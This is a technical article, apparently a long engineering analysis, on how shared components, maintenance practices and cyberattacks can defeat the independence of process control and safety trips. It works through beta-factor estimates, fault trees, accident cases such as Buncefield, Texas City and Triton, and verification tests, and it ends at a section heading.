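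One sensor alone has a risk reduction factor of about 230. Two independent sensors would reach 39,000, but common-cause failures limit the pair to 4,100. Adding the second sensor can multiply the factor by at most 1/β, which is 20, the same kind of limit as 1/c.

A third sensor that could also trip the heater would lower the PFD only to about 0.00022, because the common-cause term stays the same. Many plants install three sensors and require two to agree, which prevents most spurious trips. By Kenexis' formula, that arrangement has a PFD of about 0.0003, slightly worse than the pair. Testing the pair twice a year would roughly halve its PFD to 0.00012. However, the formula assumes that every test finds every fault and leaves the sensors as good as new. A technician who miscalibrates both sensors during the test creates a common-cause failure just when the formula resets the risk to zero.

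The beta-factor model describes devices within one system, but Arvin Creef of the safety-system manufacturer HIMA argues in *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems* for applying the idea to the BPCS and SIS together. He reasons that both are meant to keep the plant safe in an upset, so they are in effect two channels of one system. An owner should then look for *coupling factors*, the features that expose both channels to the same cause of failure. His examples are a shared configuration tool, input and output technology, network, signal database or design team.

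HIMA has a commercial interest in separate safety systems, and Creef goes too far when he says that traditional separate systems had no coupling factors. The same technicians often maintained both systems, and the same process fluid could plug both sets of sensors. His main argument is still sound and is the reasoning behind c. The fraction c differs from beta in that beta usually describes similar devices with the same failure rate, while c starts from the failures of the control system, which typically fails far more often than the trip.

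### Fault trees and shared processors

When layers share identifiable parts, an analyst can calculate the effect directly with a *fault tree*, which starts with an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An OR gate means any one of the failures below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, recommends fault trees wherever an analyst cannot ignore the dependence between layers. Fault trees require special software and people who know how to use it.

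In this example, two protective functions in the heater's BPCS share only the processor. Each has its own sensor, input card, output card and output device. Either function can prevent the accident, so the unwanted event is the failure of both.

The analyst reduces the tree to its *minimal cut sets*, which are combinations of failures that cause the event but would not if any one failure were removed. Of the 17 here, one is the processor on its own, because its failure stops both functions. The other 16 are pairs of failures, one from each function's four separate parts. A failed sensor together with a failed processor is not a minimal cut set, because the processor failure alone causes the event.

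Suppose, for illustration, that the separate parts of each function have a combined PFD of 0.05 and the processor has a PFD of 0.002:

PFD of both functions together ≈ 0.002 + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0045

Together, the two functions reduce risk by a factor of about 220. An analyst who treated them as independent would multiply 0.052 by 0.052 and claim a factor of about 370. A factor of 1,000 is impossible with this design because it requires a PFD of 0.001, and the shared processor alone contributes 0.002. Adding a third function on the same processor would raise the factor only to about 470.

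These figures agree with Ed Marszal's finding that such a pair can reach 100 but not 1,000. He says on the Kenexis podcast that he discussed this in a 2003 ISA conference paper. His company sells fault-tree software, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The conclusion depends on the processor being much more reliable than the sensors and valves. If the processor's PFD were 0.02, the pair could not reach even 50.

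The joint-failure formula shows why the same sharing does much more harm to an SIS. By the conference abstract's estimate, the logic solver causes about one in a hundred control-loop failures, so c is about 0.01 for a protection on the same processor. Sharing the processor lowers the risk reduction factor of a BPCS protection with a PFD of 0.1 only from 10 to 9.2, but lowers that of a trip with a PFD of 0.001 from 1,000 to 91. These figures assume that every processor failure also disables the trip. A safety-certified controller that detects most of its own faults and cuts power to its outputs would do considerably better.

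A fault tree contains only the failures the analyst thought of. If two sensors have separate connections to the same sticky liquid, the analyst has to add "both connections plug" as an event and give it a probability, which usually means choosing a beta. Foord and colleagues therefore consider it essential to vary the data and assumptions and see how much the result changes.

### A shared transmitter or valve

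A fault tree can also supply the analysis that clause 11.2.10 of IEC 61511 requires before the BPCS and SIS may share a device whose failure would defeat the trip. In the tree, the shared device is a cut set on its own because its failure alone would cause the accident.

The heater's flow transmitter could be a vortex meter, a common design for which Kenexis gives a typical rate of 3.5 failures per million hours. For a low-flow trip, half of these failures are dangerous, and the meter's self-checks detect a fifth of the dangerous ones. That leaves 1.4 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, or about 0.012 a year. If the BPCS and SIS share this transmitter and the control loop fails 0.1 times a year in total, c is about 0.12. A trip with a PFD of 0.001 then actually reduces risk by a factor of about 8, which is below SIL 1.

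The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because some transmitter failures disable the trip without causing a loss of flow. If a transmitter freezes at exactly its target reading, for example, the controller has nothing to correct. If only half of the failures cause a demand, the risk reduction is about 16. In either case, the heater misses its accident target by a wide margin, even with credit for the operator's alarm.

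Steve Gandy of the safety consultancy exida says the shared device is often the final element. He says a shared valve must be certified or have a documented record of good service, and needs a common-cause analysis.

A second fuel valve that only the SIS uses is the obvious remedy, and it shows how far common cause limits the benefit. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, estimate that a shutdown valve on an oil or gas installation has 2.3 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, about 0.02 a year, and a beta of 8 percent. Suppose the shared valve sticks open at that rate and, in the worst case, overheats the tubes each time:

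- **The shared valve alone:** 0.02 accidents a year, or one in 50 years.
- **With a dedicated second valve, tested yearly:** 0.02 × (0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08) ≈ 0.0018 accidents a year, or one in about 560 years.

The second valve has a PFD of 0.01, so an analyst who assumed independence would expect it to cut accidents by a factor of 100. The actual factor is about 11, and common-cause failures account for about 90 percent of the remaining accidents. The beta of 8 percent is for similar valves. A control valve and a shut-off valve of different designs should share fewer causes of failure, and with a beta of 2 percent, accidents would occur about once in 1,700 years. The estimated accident rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of beta.

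### Where values of beta come from

The first source is judgement, organised as a checklist. Part 6 of IEC 61508 contains about 40 yes-or-no questions in eight groups, including physical separation, diversity, procedures, training and control of the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta of 0.5 to 5 percent for logic solvers and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and final elements. Hauge and colleagues find the method insensitive, because the designer usually has to improve several answers to reach the next value of beta. Better separation between two devices, for example, may earn points without changing beta. Some questions are also too general to answer during design.

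An older method, which Humphreys published in 1987, allowed values from 0.01 to 30 percent. Kenexis suggests 10 percent for sensors and 5 percent for final elements, and calls both conservative.

The second source is maintenance records, which are scarce outside the nuclear industry. Hauge and colleagues, at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations with the staff who worked there. They looked for similar devices that had failed from the same cause at about the same time. They suggest betas of 11 to 20 percent, up from 5 to 7 percent in SINTEF's previous handbook. The new value is 15 percent for process transmitters and 12 percent for shutdown valves. The values Kenexis calls conservative are lower than both.

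With a beta of 15 percent, the heater's pair of flow sensors has a PFD of 0.00068, nearly three times the earlier result. Betas at the low and high ends of the IEC checklist's range give PFDs of 0.00007 and 0.00046.

#### How uncertain the field data are

The level transmitters in the SINTEF study show how much depends on the method of counting. Among 346 transmitters, 54 had dangerous undetected failures. Of these, 41 failed singly and 13 failed in three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Hauge and colleagues calculated beta in three ways:

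- **Count every transmitter in a common-cause event.** This gives 13/54, or 24 percent. It probably overstates beta for a redundant pair, because the transmitters that failed together did not necessarily protect the same equipment.
- **Count each event as two failures.** This gives 6/47, or 13 percent. It probably understates beta, because it treats the event with nine failures as if only two transmitters had failed.
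- **Allow for the size of the group.** Given that one transmitter has failed, this estimates the chance that another in its group has failed too. The records did not show how the transmitters were grouped, so the researchers assumed groups of nine, the size of the largest event. The result is 18 percent.

One event with nine failures largely determines the first and third estimates. There were only 11 dangerous failures and two common-cause events for flow transmitters, the kind the heater uses, so the researchers used the value for level and pressure transmitters instead.

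The estimated beta for shutdown valves also ranged from 5 percent at one installation to 40 percent at another. On one installation, every dangerous undetected failure of a fire damper had a common cause. An industry average may therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three for a particular plant. Using the plant's own records may not correct the error, because staff at the sites studied had often failed to notice that several failures had the same cause.

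SINTEF's own beta for shutdown valves went from 5 percent in 2013 to 12 percent in 2015 and 8 percent in 2021, although the 2021 handbook bases its common-cause values on the same field study. The failure rates can also look more certain than they are. Ottermo and colleagues give a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 2.6 failures per million hours for shutdown valves, but the rates at individual facilities range from 1.1 to 6.9. The interval describes the population average well but is little help in predicting the rate at another plant.

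The largest gap in the field data is for logic solvers. Hauge and colleagues left them out because the installations did not label logic components separately and there were too few failures to analyse. Ottermo and colleagues relied particularly heavily on expert judgement for control logic. The field data therefore help in estimating how often two sensors or two valves fail together, but include no measured value of c for a BPCS and an SIS that share a processor, network or engineering tool.

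The next edition of IEC 61508 will add guidance but won't fill this gap. IEC (2025) published a draft of Part 6 that includes new ways to estimate beta for circuit boards and complex chips and a worked example of protection layers that share parts. According to IEC (2026), the new Part 2 will contain requirements on common cause failures. Voting on both parts closed on 13 November 2026.

### Numbers for faults that are not random

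A sensor that corrodes can fail at any time, so a failure rate describes it reasonably well. But a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever a particular set of inputs occurs. If the same mistake is in the BPCS and the SIS, both will fail every time those inputs occur. Critics can fairly ask what it means to say that 1 percent of control failures involve such a mistake, and where the 1 percent came from.

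The IEC's draft standard states that the probability of systematic failures, those built in by human error, "cannot in general be quantified". Its method for calculating beta, the fraction of failures that share a common cause, covers only hardware-related causes. For systematic faults, the standard relies on competent staff, prescribed development techniques and independent assessment. A designer who meets all the requirements may then claim the target probability of failure on demand (PFD).

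But leaving the number out is also a guess, because it sets c to zero, the most optimistic value possible. A team that multiplies the PFDs of two layers programmed with the same tool is assuming that the tool will never put the same fault into both.

People can also count some systematic faults. Many of the common-cause events in the SINTEF study were human mistakes. Nineteen shutdown valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections, and eleven had been designed to fail open when they should have failed closed. In two others, somebody had mounted the solenoid valves wrongly during a modification. Hauge and colleagues attribute 45 percent of the common-cause problems with shutdown valves to design and 35 percent to operation, maintenance and modification. A company with thousands of valves can estimate how often such mistakes occur, even though nobody could have predicted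 any particular one.

That reply is weaker for software. The study recorded one case in which a software error kept two blowdown valves from opening, which is far too little data to estimate a rate. A new program has no service history, and experience with a previous version may not apply after a change. For a shared program or engineering tool, any precise value of c is indeed a guess, and an owner should not use it to prove that a design is safe.

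The number is more useful for rejecting a design. An engineer can calculate how small c would have to be and ask whether anyone can defend that value. With a trip PFD of 0.0005, the heater can tolerate one joint failure in 2,000 dangerous control failures. If the BPCS and SIS run on one processor, the team would have to show that the processor, its software and its engineering tool together disable both systems no more often than that. If the team can argue only that c is between 0.001 and 0.1, the risk reduction could be anywhere from 10 to 670. A better trip would not remove that uncertainty, so the team should separate the shared parts.

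## Accidents in which control and protection failed together

The Buncefield fuel depot in England and the Texas City refinery in the United States each had a high-level switch whose sensor was separate from the gauge that operators watched. In 2005, both sites had an overflow because the gauge gave a false reading while the switch was out of order. An engineer estimating the joint-failure fraction, c, from a parts list would have found that the gauge and switch shared almost no parts. The failures were linked mostly by how people tested, repaired and understood the equipment.

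### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Buncefield's Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. *Buncefield*, the Competent Authority's 2011 report, issued jointly by the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, describes two defences against an overflow. An automatic gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room and had three alarms set at different heights. If the petrol rose past all three, an independent high-level switch was supposed to close the pipeline valves and sound its own alarm.

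At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and its display froze while the tank kept filling. None of the three alarms sounded, because they all used the frozen reading. Supervisors relied on those alarms to know when to stop a delivery. The only screen could fully show just one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The switch did not operate either. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people.

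#### Why the switch did not act

The switch had a lever that let technicians test it without filling the tank. In normal operation the lever was horizontal, and the tank's floating lid would trigger the shutdown by lifting a weight. Raising the lever activated the alarm circuit just as a full tank would. The lowered position was useful only on tanks where the same model detected a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch.

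A padlock should have held the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, never explained this to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was meant to deter tampering, so they left it off. After each test, the lever was either already down or free to fall.

The switch could therefore pass a test and be useless as soon as the technician left. More frequent tests, which lower the calculated PFD, would only have created more chances for the lever to end up in the wrong position. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. This is better than a padlock because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

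#### What linked the gauge and the switch

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. That is about 50 times a year, whereas analysts would normally assume 0.1 failures a year for a control loop in a layer-of-protection analysis. The gauge would have placed a demand on the switch only when it stuck near the end of a delivery. But if even one in ten of the failures happened then, the switch faced five demands a year, too many for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) to be a suitable measure.

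Supervisors often freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called in Motherwell, which had installed the switch and also maintained the gauge. Nobody established why the gauge kept sticking, and the defect log did not record the 14 failures. The Competent Authority points out that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was so often inoperable. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because he no longer trusted the gauge.

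Managers had also become used to running without this layer of protection. They knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 had failed, but kept using the tank until the new one arrived in July. Another busy petrol tank had run for at least nine months without such a switch.

The site's safety report required a management-of-change review, a formal assessment before equipment is altered, when the switch was replaced, but nobody carried it out. The review should have exposed the problem with the lever. Having a second person look at the lever after each test would have been a much easier check.

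The frozen gauge was also detectable on the night. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level stayed still during a delivery. The supervisors could not easily check the level against the flow themselves, because they had no access to flow data for this pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The emergency stop button on their screen would not have worked, because nobody had ever connected it.

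### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower 170 feet tall for more than three hours while the outlet valve was shut. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack that vented to the open air. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists a series of instruments that should have warned the operators:

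| Instrument | What it should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | Show the level in the bottom 9 feet of the tower | Read 78 percent and falling when the liquid was 158 feet deep |
| High-level alarm on the transmitter | Sound at 7.6 feet | Sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but operators routinely filled past it |
| Separate hardwired high-level switch | Sound at 7.9 feet | Stayed silent because worn, misaligned parts had jammed |
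| Sight glass | Let someone beside the tower see the level | Unreadable, as it had been for years |
| Alarm on the drum below the stack | Warn that liquid was collecting there | Stayed silent because its float was damaged |

The transmitter's error was especially misleading. The instrument measured the liquid's buoyant force on a submerged element. Once liquid covers such an element completely, the reading depends on the liquid's density and no longer on its depth. The liquid became less dense as it warmed, so the reading fell from 97 to 78 percent while the tower filled. Operators expected the level to drop during heating, so the false reading looked normal to them.

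The switch's silence made matters worse because the operator at the controls took it as confirmation that the level had fallen. The alarm should have been sounding since the night shift, when the transmitter read 99 percent, because the switch was set at the equivalent of about 78 percent. Neither the procedures nor the training materials gave that setting. Anyone who had known it could have compared it with the transmitter reading and recognised that the alarm had failed.

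#### Whether an independent trip existed

The tower had no automatic shutdown on high level. Both high-level alarms relied on an operator to stop the feed, so the separate switch was independent only up to the point where the operator had to respond. A layer-of-protection analysis would have counted that operator's response as at most one layer of protection. The refinery had not planned to apply the method to this unit until 2008.

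Operators had already overfilled another tower in the same unit in 1994. After a similar accident that year at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the Health and Safety Executive recommended automatic devices that would shut off the feed to an overfilling tower. The CSB recommends a safety instrumented system, independent of normal controls, where overfilling could have severe consequences. An automatic trip would not have depended on the operator, but it would still have needed a working sensor, and the jammed switch that failed to set off the alarm would not have set off a trip either.

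The furnace that heated the tower did have an automatic trip. When flow was low, it closed the same valve that regulated the fuel gas. Operators said they kept the tower's level high partly because losing the flow from the bottom would trip the furnace and stop the start-up. The trip protected against one hazard but gave operators a reason to move closer to another, and an analysis of each trip on its own would be unlikely to reveal this.

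#### What linked the instruments

The level instruments had different parts but were all poorly maintained. A 1993 hazard study had counted them as safeguards against overfilling, yet the refinery left them off its list of critical instruments. Technicians had no written procedures for testing them, and the CSB found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years. As at Buncefield, testing missed a critical part of the device. Technicians often tested the drum alarm by pushing its float with a rod, which hid a defect in the float.

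A separate safety review had relied on the transmitter and its alarm to conclude that overfilling the tower was not a credible event. That conclusion removed the reason to provide better protection, and nobody checked whether the transmitter and alarm worked.

On the day before the explosion, technicians started testing the critical alarms, which would have revealed most of these faults, but a supervisor told them to stop because there was no time. He then initialled the start-up procedure to record the checks as complete. Managers also skipped the formal safety review that the refinery normally required before a restart. Operators had already reported the transmitter and the sight glass as faulty, and supervisors had put off repairing the transmitter until after the start-up.

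Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have revealed the danger even with every level instrument broken, but the control system displayed the two flows on different screens. At 10:10 a.m. the meters showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. The second reading was false, since the outlet valve was shut. Even so, the two readings together indicated that the tower was gaining almost 16,000 barrels a day.

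### The attack on a Saudi plant in 2017

In 2017, intruders installed malicious software, known as Triton or Trisis, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Hart Energy reports that the British government has said the plant was in Saudi Arabia. The safety controllers were separate devices from the process controllers, but equipment and networks connected them to the rest of the company. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the business and plant networks to reach the safety system.

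The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed the software to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. No court has tested that allegation. CyberScoop quotes a US Treasury statement that the attackers also targeted the plant's control system. An intruder who controlled both systems could create a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it at the same time. A joint-failure fraction based on equipment failures does not account for that case, because the attacker decides when the two coincide.

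Instead, bugs in the malicious software caused a fault, and several safety controllers detected it and put the plant into its safe state. The Department of Justice counts two such shutdowns. The process itself was not in danger, so an operator could reasonably have taken them for spurious trips, but the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. This outcome was due partly to the controllers' self-checks and partly to the attackers' poor programming, which a plant can't count on.

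IEC 61511 already required a security risk assessment before the attack, and later guidance was more specific about connections. The FBI now recommends an isolated network for the safety system and a workstation that never connects to any other network, which is stricter than IEC's rule for workstations. It recommends that other systems receive any safety data they need through a one-way gateway. It also recommends locked cabinets, audits of the physical keys, and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller's key switch permits programming.

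A plant could also have made most of these checks beforehand. They required tracing every route from an office computer to a safety controller, including those that existed only for convenience. The manufacturer corrected the weakness in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but older versions were still in use in 2022. The FBI warns that attackers could design a similar attack for other makes.

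### The Martinez heater

In the 2023 tube rupture at Martinez, the failures were linked through the process piping. The heater had a low-flow trip and a trip for high temperature downstream. Neither detected the problem, according to a CSB update issued before the final report.

The open bypass valve that kept the flow meter's reading normal also made the second trip's temperature reading misleading, because the bypassed liquid rejoined the main pipe before the temperature sensor. That sensor would have measured a mixture of hot liquid from the heater and cooler liquid from the bypass. The open valve left too little flow in the tubes and kept both trips from detecting the problem, much as a faulty sensor does when control and shutdown share it. But the valve was not part of either trip, so a list of their components would not have included it.

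CSB attributes the rupture to the lack of flow combined with afterburning, in which poor combustion leaves fuel to burn beyond the burners. The accident caused about $350 million in damage, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2025). The board has recommended revising API RP 556, the American Petroleum Institute's guidance on instruments and protective systems for gas-fired heaters.

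Someone inspecting the pipes before start-up could have found the open valve. At the design stage, engineers doing a failure analysis could have checked what each trip would measure with the bypass open. Such an analysis has to include valves and pipework, because the two trips would have looked independent to anyone who checked only the electronics.

### Different causes get past different kinds of separation

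A plant that defends itself well against one of these causes may have no defence against another:

| Cause | What it disabled | Separation that did not help | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gauge stuck at random (Buncefield) | The level display and three alarms | Alarms set at different heights | A working sensor outside the gauge |
| Poor testing and maintenance (Buncefield and Texas City) | The separate high-level switches | Separate sensors | A check of the switch's condition after testing and before start-up |
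| Deliberate intrusion (Saudi Arabia) | The safety controllers, had the software worked | Separate controllers | No network route to the controllers |
| A valve left open (Martinez) | Low-flow and high-temperature trips | Measuring different quantities | A trip on tube temperature, or a check of valve positions |

Random failure is the easiest of these to design against. When the gauge at Buncefield failed, three alarms failed with it because they used the same reading, and a working second sensor would have been enough. Separate hardware does not protect against poor maintenance, because the same people and habits affect both sets of instruments. An air gap would not have prevented the problem with the lever at Buncefield, and even the most careful technician could not have stopped an intruder who was changing the safety controllers over a network.

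Using different kinds of protection system gives some security against an attack. The software used in the 2017 attack worked only on one controller model with particular firmware versions, so the attackers would have needed a separate effort to defeat a second system of a different kind. The software could not have affected a relief valve or a relay.

The two high-level switches also show a limit of the joint-failure fraction, c. They had probably failed long before the gauges misled anyone, so the gauge failures did not cause the switch failures. In the formula h = r[(1 − c)P + c], a switch that is always dead has a PFD, P, of 1, so the accident frequency h equals the rate of control failures r whatever the value of c. A plant that reduces c to zero by removing every shared part still gets no protection from a device that is not kept in working order.

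### What investigated accidents leave out

None of these cases shows how often independent protection fails. Estimating c requires counting both the control failures that disabled the protection and those that did not, and investigators mostly see the first kind. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 4 of Incident Reports* brings the number of serious incidents in that series to 94, but nobody publishes a matching list of heaters that lost flow and shut down safely.

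Even the detailed records from these sites are not enough to estimate c. The Buncefield gauge stuck 14 times and the tank overflowed once, but this does not make c 1 in 14, because the investigation does not give the number of times the petrol came near the switch, and supervisors dealt with some of the failures themselves. At Texas City, most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedures without causing such a disaster, but the tower had no high-level trip, so these start-ups provide no evidence about independence.

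The 2017 attack has the opposite bias, because it was discovered only when the protection system acted. Better-written attack software might have caused no shutdown and stayed in place until a real emergency. This case is therefore not evidence that a safety system usually trips when someone tampers with it.

Accident reports are much more useful for disproving a claim of independence than for supporting one. A team that says its gauge and its switch cannot fail together has to explain why the mistakes in these reports could not happen at its own plant. To support a low value of c, the team would need a record of every dangerous control failure and whether the protection still worked each time.

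Such a record takes a long time to build. If a company saw 300 dangerous control failures and the protection was available every time, it could be 95 percent confident that c was below about 0.01. With 500 control loops that each have 0.1 such failures a year, collecting that many would take six years. Showing that c was below 0.0005, the limit for the heater with a trip PFD of 0.0005, would take about 120 years.

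## Verifying independence before start-up and during operation

A plant has to decide before start-up whether a heater's trip is independent, using drawings, inspections and tests, because finding out from operating experience could take decades. It then has to keep checking for as long as the heater runs. IEC 61511 spreads this work over several clauses. In order, the steps are to trace each SIF from sensor to valve, list everything it shares with the BPCS and the other protection layers, assess each shared item, test the finished system, have independent people assess the result, and return to the affected steps after every change.

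### Tracing a trip on paper and on site

The reviewer starts from the safety requirements specification (SRS) and follows the signal. For the heater's low-flow trip, the drawings and program listings should show the flow meter, its cable, the input card, the logic, the output card and the fuel valves. The reviewer then checks everything that path needs to work and everything that can send it a command. On the Kenexis podcast, Ed Marszal reads out a useful starting list from the 2016 edition's note about layers within the BPCS. The list includes processors, input and output modules, relays, field devices, programming networks, program databases, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools. The reviewer has to add power, instrument air, pipework and people.

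Document review is quick enough to cover every SIF, and it can reveal things that aren't visible in the plant, such as a shared program database. But it fails wherever the drawings are out of date, so engineers also do a *walkdown*, in which they compare the drawings with the equipment in the plant. At the heater, they would read the tag on each meter, follow its cable to the cabinet, find the breaker that feeds it, and note every branch and valve between the meter and the tubes. A walkdown shows the plant only as it is that day, and a valve that is closed during the inspection may be open next month. It also doesn't show software settings.

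For each item on the list, the reviewers then ask whether one fault in it, or one mistake by someone working on it, could prevent the trip when the heater needs it. To answer this, they apply the four common-cause factors from clause 9. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of the 2003 edition says a hazard team may be unable to recognise common causes early on, because nobody has yet designed the protection system. It calls for reassessing the integrity requirements once the design is complete. The heater's required PFD of 0.001 is provisional until that reassessment.

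### The low-flow trip as a dependency table

Suppose the heater has an integrated architecture, with separate logic solvers on a common network. An item passes if the evidence shows that no single fault in it can stop the trip, or that any fault that would stop the trip also closes the fuel valves, and it fails if there is no evidence.

| Item | What the reviewers found | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
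| Flow meter | One for each system | Drawings, tags on site | Pass |
| Process connections | Separate, but the same liquid could plug both | Walkdown, repair history | Fail |
| Pipework | A bypass line leaves the pipe after both meters | Piping drawing, walkdown | Fail |
| Wiring and cards | Separate | Cables followed to the cabinet | Pass |
| Logic solver | Separate | Trip works with the BPCS stopped | Pass |
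| Network | Shared | Trip works with the network cut or flooded | Pass |
| Power | One board feeds both systems | Fuel valves close when it goes off and stay closed when it returns | Pass |
| Instrument air | Shared | Fuel valves close without it | Pass |
| Bypass command | Comes from a BPCS screen | SIS ignores unconfirmed requests | Pass |
| Engineering workstation | One for both programs | Network drawing | Fail |
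| Fuel valves | Two shut-off valves that only the SIS uses | Both close in a trip test | Pass |
| Tube-temperature alarm | Shares no sensor or card with the trip | Alarm drawing | Pass |
| Calibration | One technician, one test instrument for both meters | Work orders | Fail |

The trip fails on four items. A reviewer who checked only the components on the instrument drawing would have passed it, because its sensor, logic solver and valves are all separate from the BPCS.

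A trip on tube temperature would address both the plugged connections and the bypass line, because it detects the overheating directly. It is a new SIF, so it needs its own table. It also needs its own temperature sensors, because if it shared the alarm's sensors, the plant could no longer take credit for the operator's response to the alarm. A dedicated SIS workstation fixes the third failure. For the fourth, the plant can have a different technician calibrate the second meter in a different week, with a different instrument.

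Some of the passes are conditional. Shared power passes only because the fuel valves close when power is lost, and a function that needs power to act would not pass with the same arrangement. The table should record these reasons, because an engineer may later add a battery or change a valve without knowing that a pass depended on the original design.

### Tests before start-up

The first tests usually take place at the supplier's factory. In a *factory acceptance test*, engineers feed simulated sensor signals to the logic solver and check its outputs. Mistakes are cheap to correct at that point. Where one company has built both systems, The 61508 Association recommends using separate test methods at the factory and on site, and making sure the people involved are sufficiently independent of each other. Otherwise, an engineer who has misread the SRS may write a test that confirms the misreading.

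A factory test doesn't cover the plant's own cables, valves, power or network. Site tests do, and they should preferably run from end to end. In such a test, testers lower the flow signal and time how long the fuel valves take to close. According to Kenexis, IEC 61511 requires a design that permits testing either end to end or in segments. Each segment has to overlap the next so that no connection goes untested. If a technician injects a signal at the input card and later forces the output to move the valve, both tests can pass even if the flow meter is wired to the wrong card. Even a simple end-to-end test would have shown that nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button at Buncefield.

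Bypasses and resets need separate tests because they are commands the SIS is supposed to accept from outside. The tester bypasses one flow sensor and checks that the bypass alarm appears, that every other trip still works and that manual shutdown still closes the valves. After cancelling the bypass, the tester lowers the flow signal again, because a "normal" display doesn't prove that the trip works again. To test the reset, the tester brings the flow signal back above its limit after a trip and checks that the fuel valves stay closed. The valves must also stay closed if somebody holds the reset button down while the flow is still low.

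Test equipment, such as a calibrator used on both flow meters, can also be a common cause of failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires a functional safety assessment of development and production tools, such as simulators, measuring equipment and test equipment.

### Fault-injection tests

Ordinary tests show that the trip works while the BPCS is healthy. In a *fault-injection test*, engineers deliberately break the BPCS or a shared part and then create a demand. They should do this before hazardous material enters the plant, or during a shutdown.

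Each SIF first needs a normal run for comparison. Suppose the SRS allows ten seconds from low flow to closed fuel valves, and the heater's trip takes four. The engineers then repeat the trip under each of these faults:

| Fault | How to cause it | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| BPCS stops | Halt the main and standby controllers with the fuel control valve wide open | Fuel valves close within ten seconds of low flow |
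| Network overload | Flood the network with traffic | The same, in close to the normal four seconds |
| Network loss | Unplug the link, once normally and once with a bypass active | The trip works, and the bypass behaves as the SRS specifies |
| False values | Send an unconfirmed bypass, a frozen reading, an impossible number and a new trip limit | The SIS refuses the commands and still trips on its own flow reading |
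| Loss of shared power | Open each breaker in turn, then close it | Fuel valves close, or the trip still works on a second supply. Valves that closed stay closed when power returns |
| Workstation fault | Disconnect it, then try to load a program with the key switch at "run" | The original program stays in place and the trip works |

A plant with an AI controller has to add that controller's own faults to the list.

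The trip time can be more informative than the pass or fail result. If the trip slows to nine seconds when the network is flooded with traffic, it still meets the ten-second limit, but something in its path depends on the network and the drawings don't show it. Heavier traffic might push the trip past the limit.

Fail-safe design can also hide a fault in the logic solver. Cutting power to the fuel valves closes them and makes the heater safe, whether or not the logic solver works. Where there is a second power supply, the useful test is to lower the flow while the system runs on that supply alone.

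Testing combinations of faults soon becomes impractical. With six faults and 20 SIFs, there are 120 single-fault tests, and testing every pair of faults would add 300. Engineers can reasonably limit themselves to pairs with a likely common origin, such as a dip in power that also restarts a network switch. More seriously, people can inject only the faults they have thought of, so a programming mistake that appears only with one odd set of inputs will probably go undetected in all of these tests.

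### How many control failures would settle the matter

In principle, experience can reveal the faults that nobody thought of. The plant would count its dangerous control failures and check each time whether the SIS was still able to act. If the true joint-failure fraction, c, were 0.01, the chance of seeing n control failures without a single joint failure would be 0.99ⁿ. To reject that value with 95 percent confidence, the chance has to fall to 5 percent or less:

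0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The plant therefore needs 299 control failures with no joint failure. One joint failure raises the number to 473.

A control loop that fails dangerously 0.1 times a year would take almost 3,000 years to produce 299 failures. A plant with 100 such loops would take about 30 years, and would replace much of the equipment in that time. After three years it would have about 30 failures, and a clean record would show only that c was below about 0.1. A clean record over all 299 failures would show that c was below about 0.01, but with c at 0.01, a trip with a PFD of 0.001 reduces risk by a factor of 91 rather than 1,000.

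The calculation also assumes that all the failures are alike and that somebody checks the SIS after every one. Most control failures don't place a demand on the SIS, so without a deliberate check nobody learns whether the trip would have worked. Adding that check to the repair order for each failed loop takes little extra work, and several plants with the same equipment could pool the results.

Injecting 299 faults is no substitute for a record of real failures, because the formula needs a random sample of the failures that really happen, and engineers choose the ones they inject. Halting the same controller 299 times provides very strong evidence about the effects of a halt but none about the effects of a corrupted program database. A single plant rarely has the necessary record, so its case has to rest mainly on structure, by showing which parts the systems do not share and why a fault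 in the shared parts cannot reach the trip.

### Proving separation inside a shared processor

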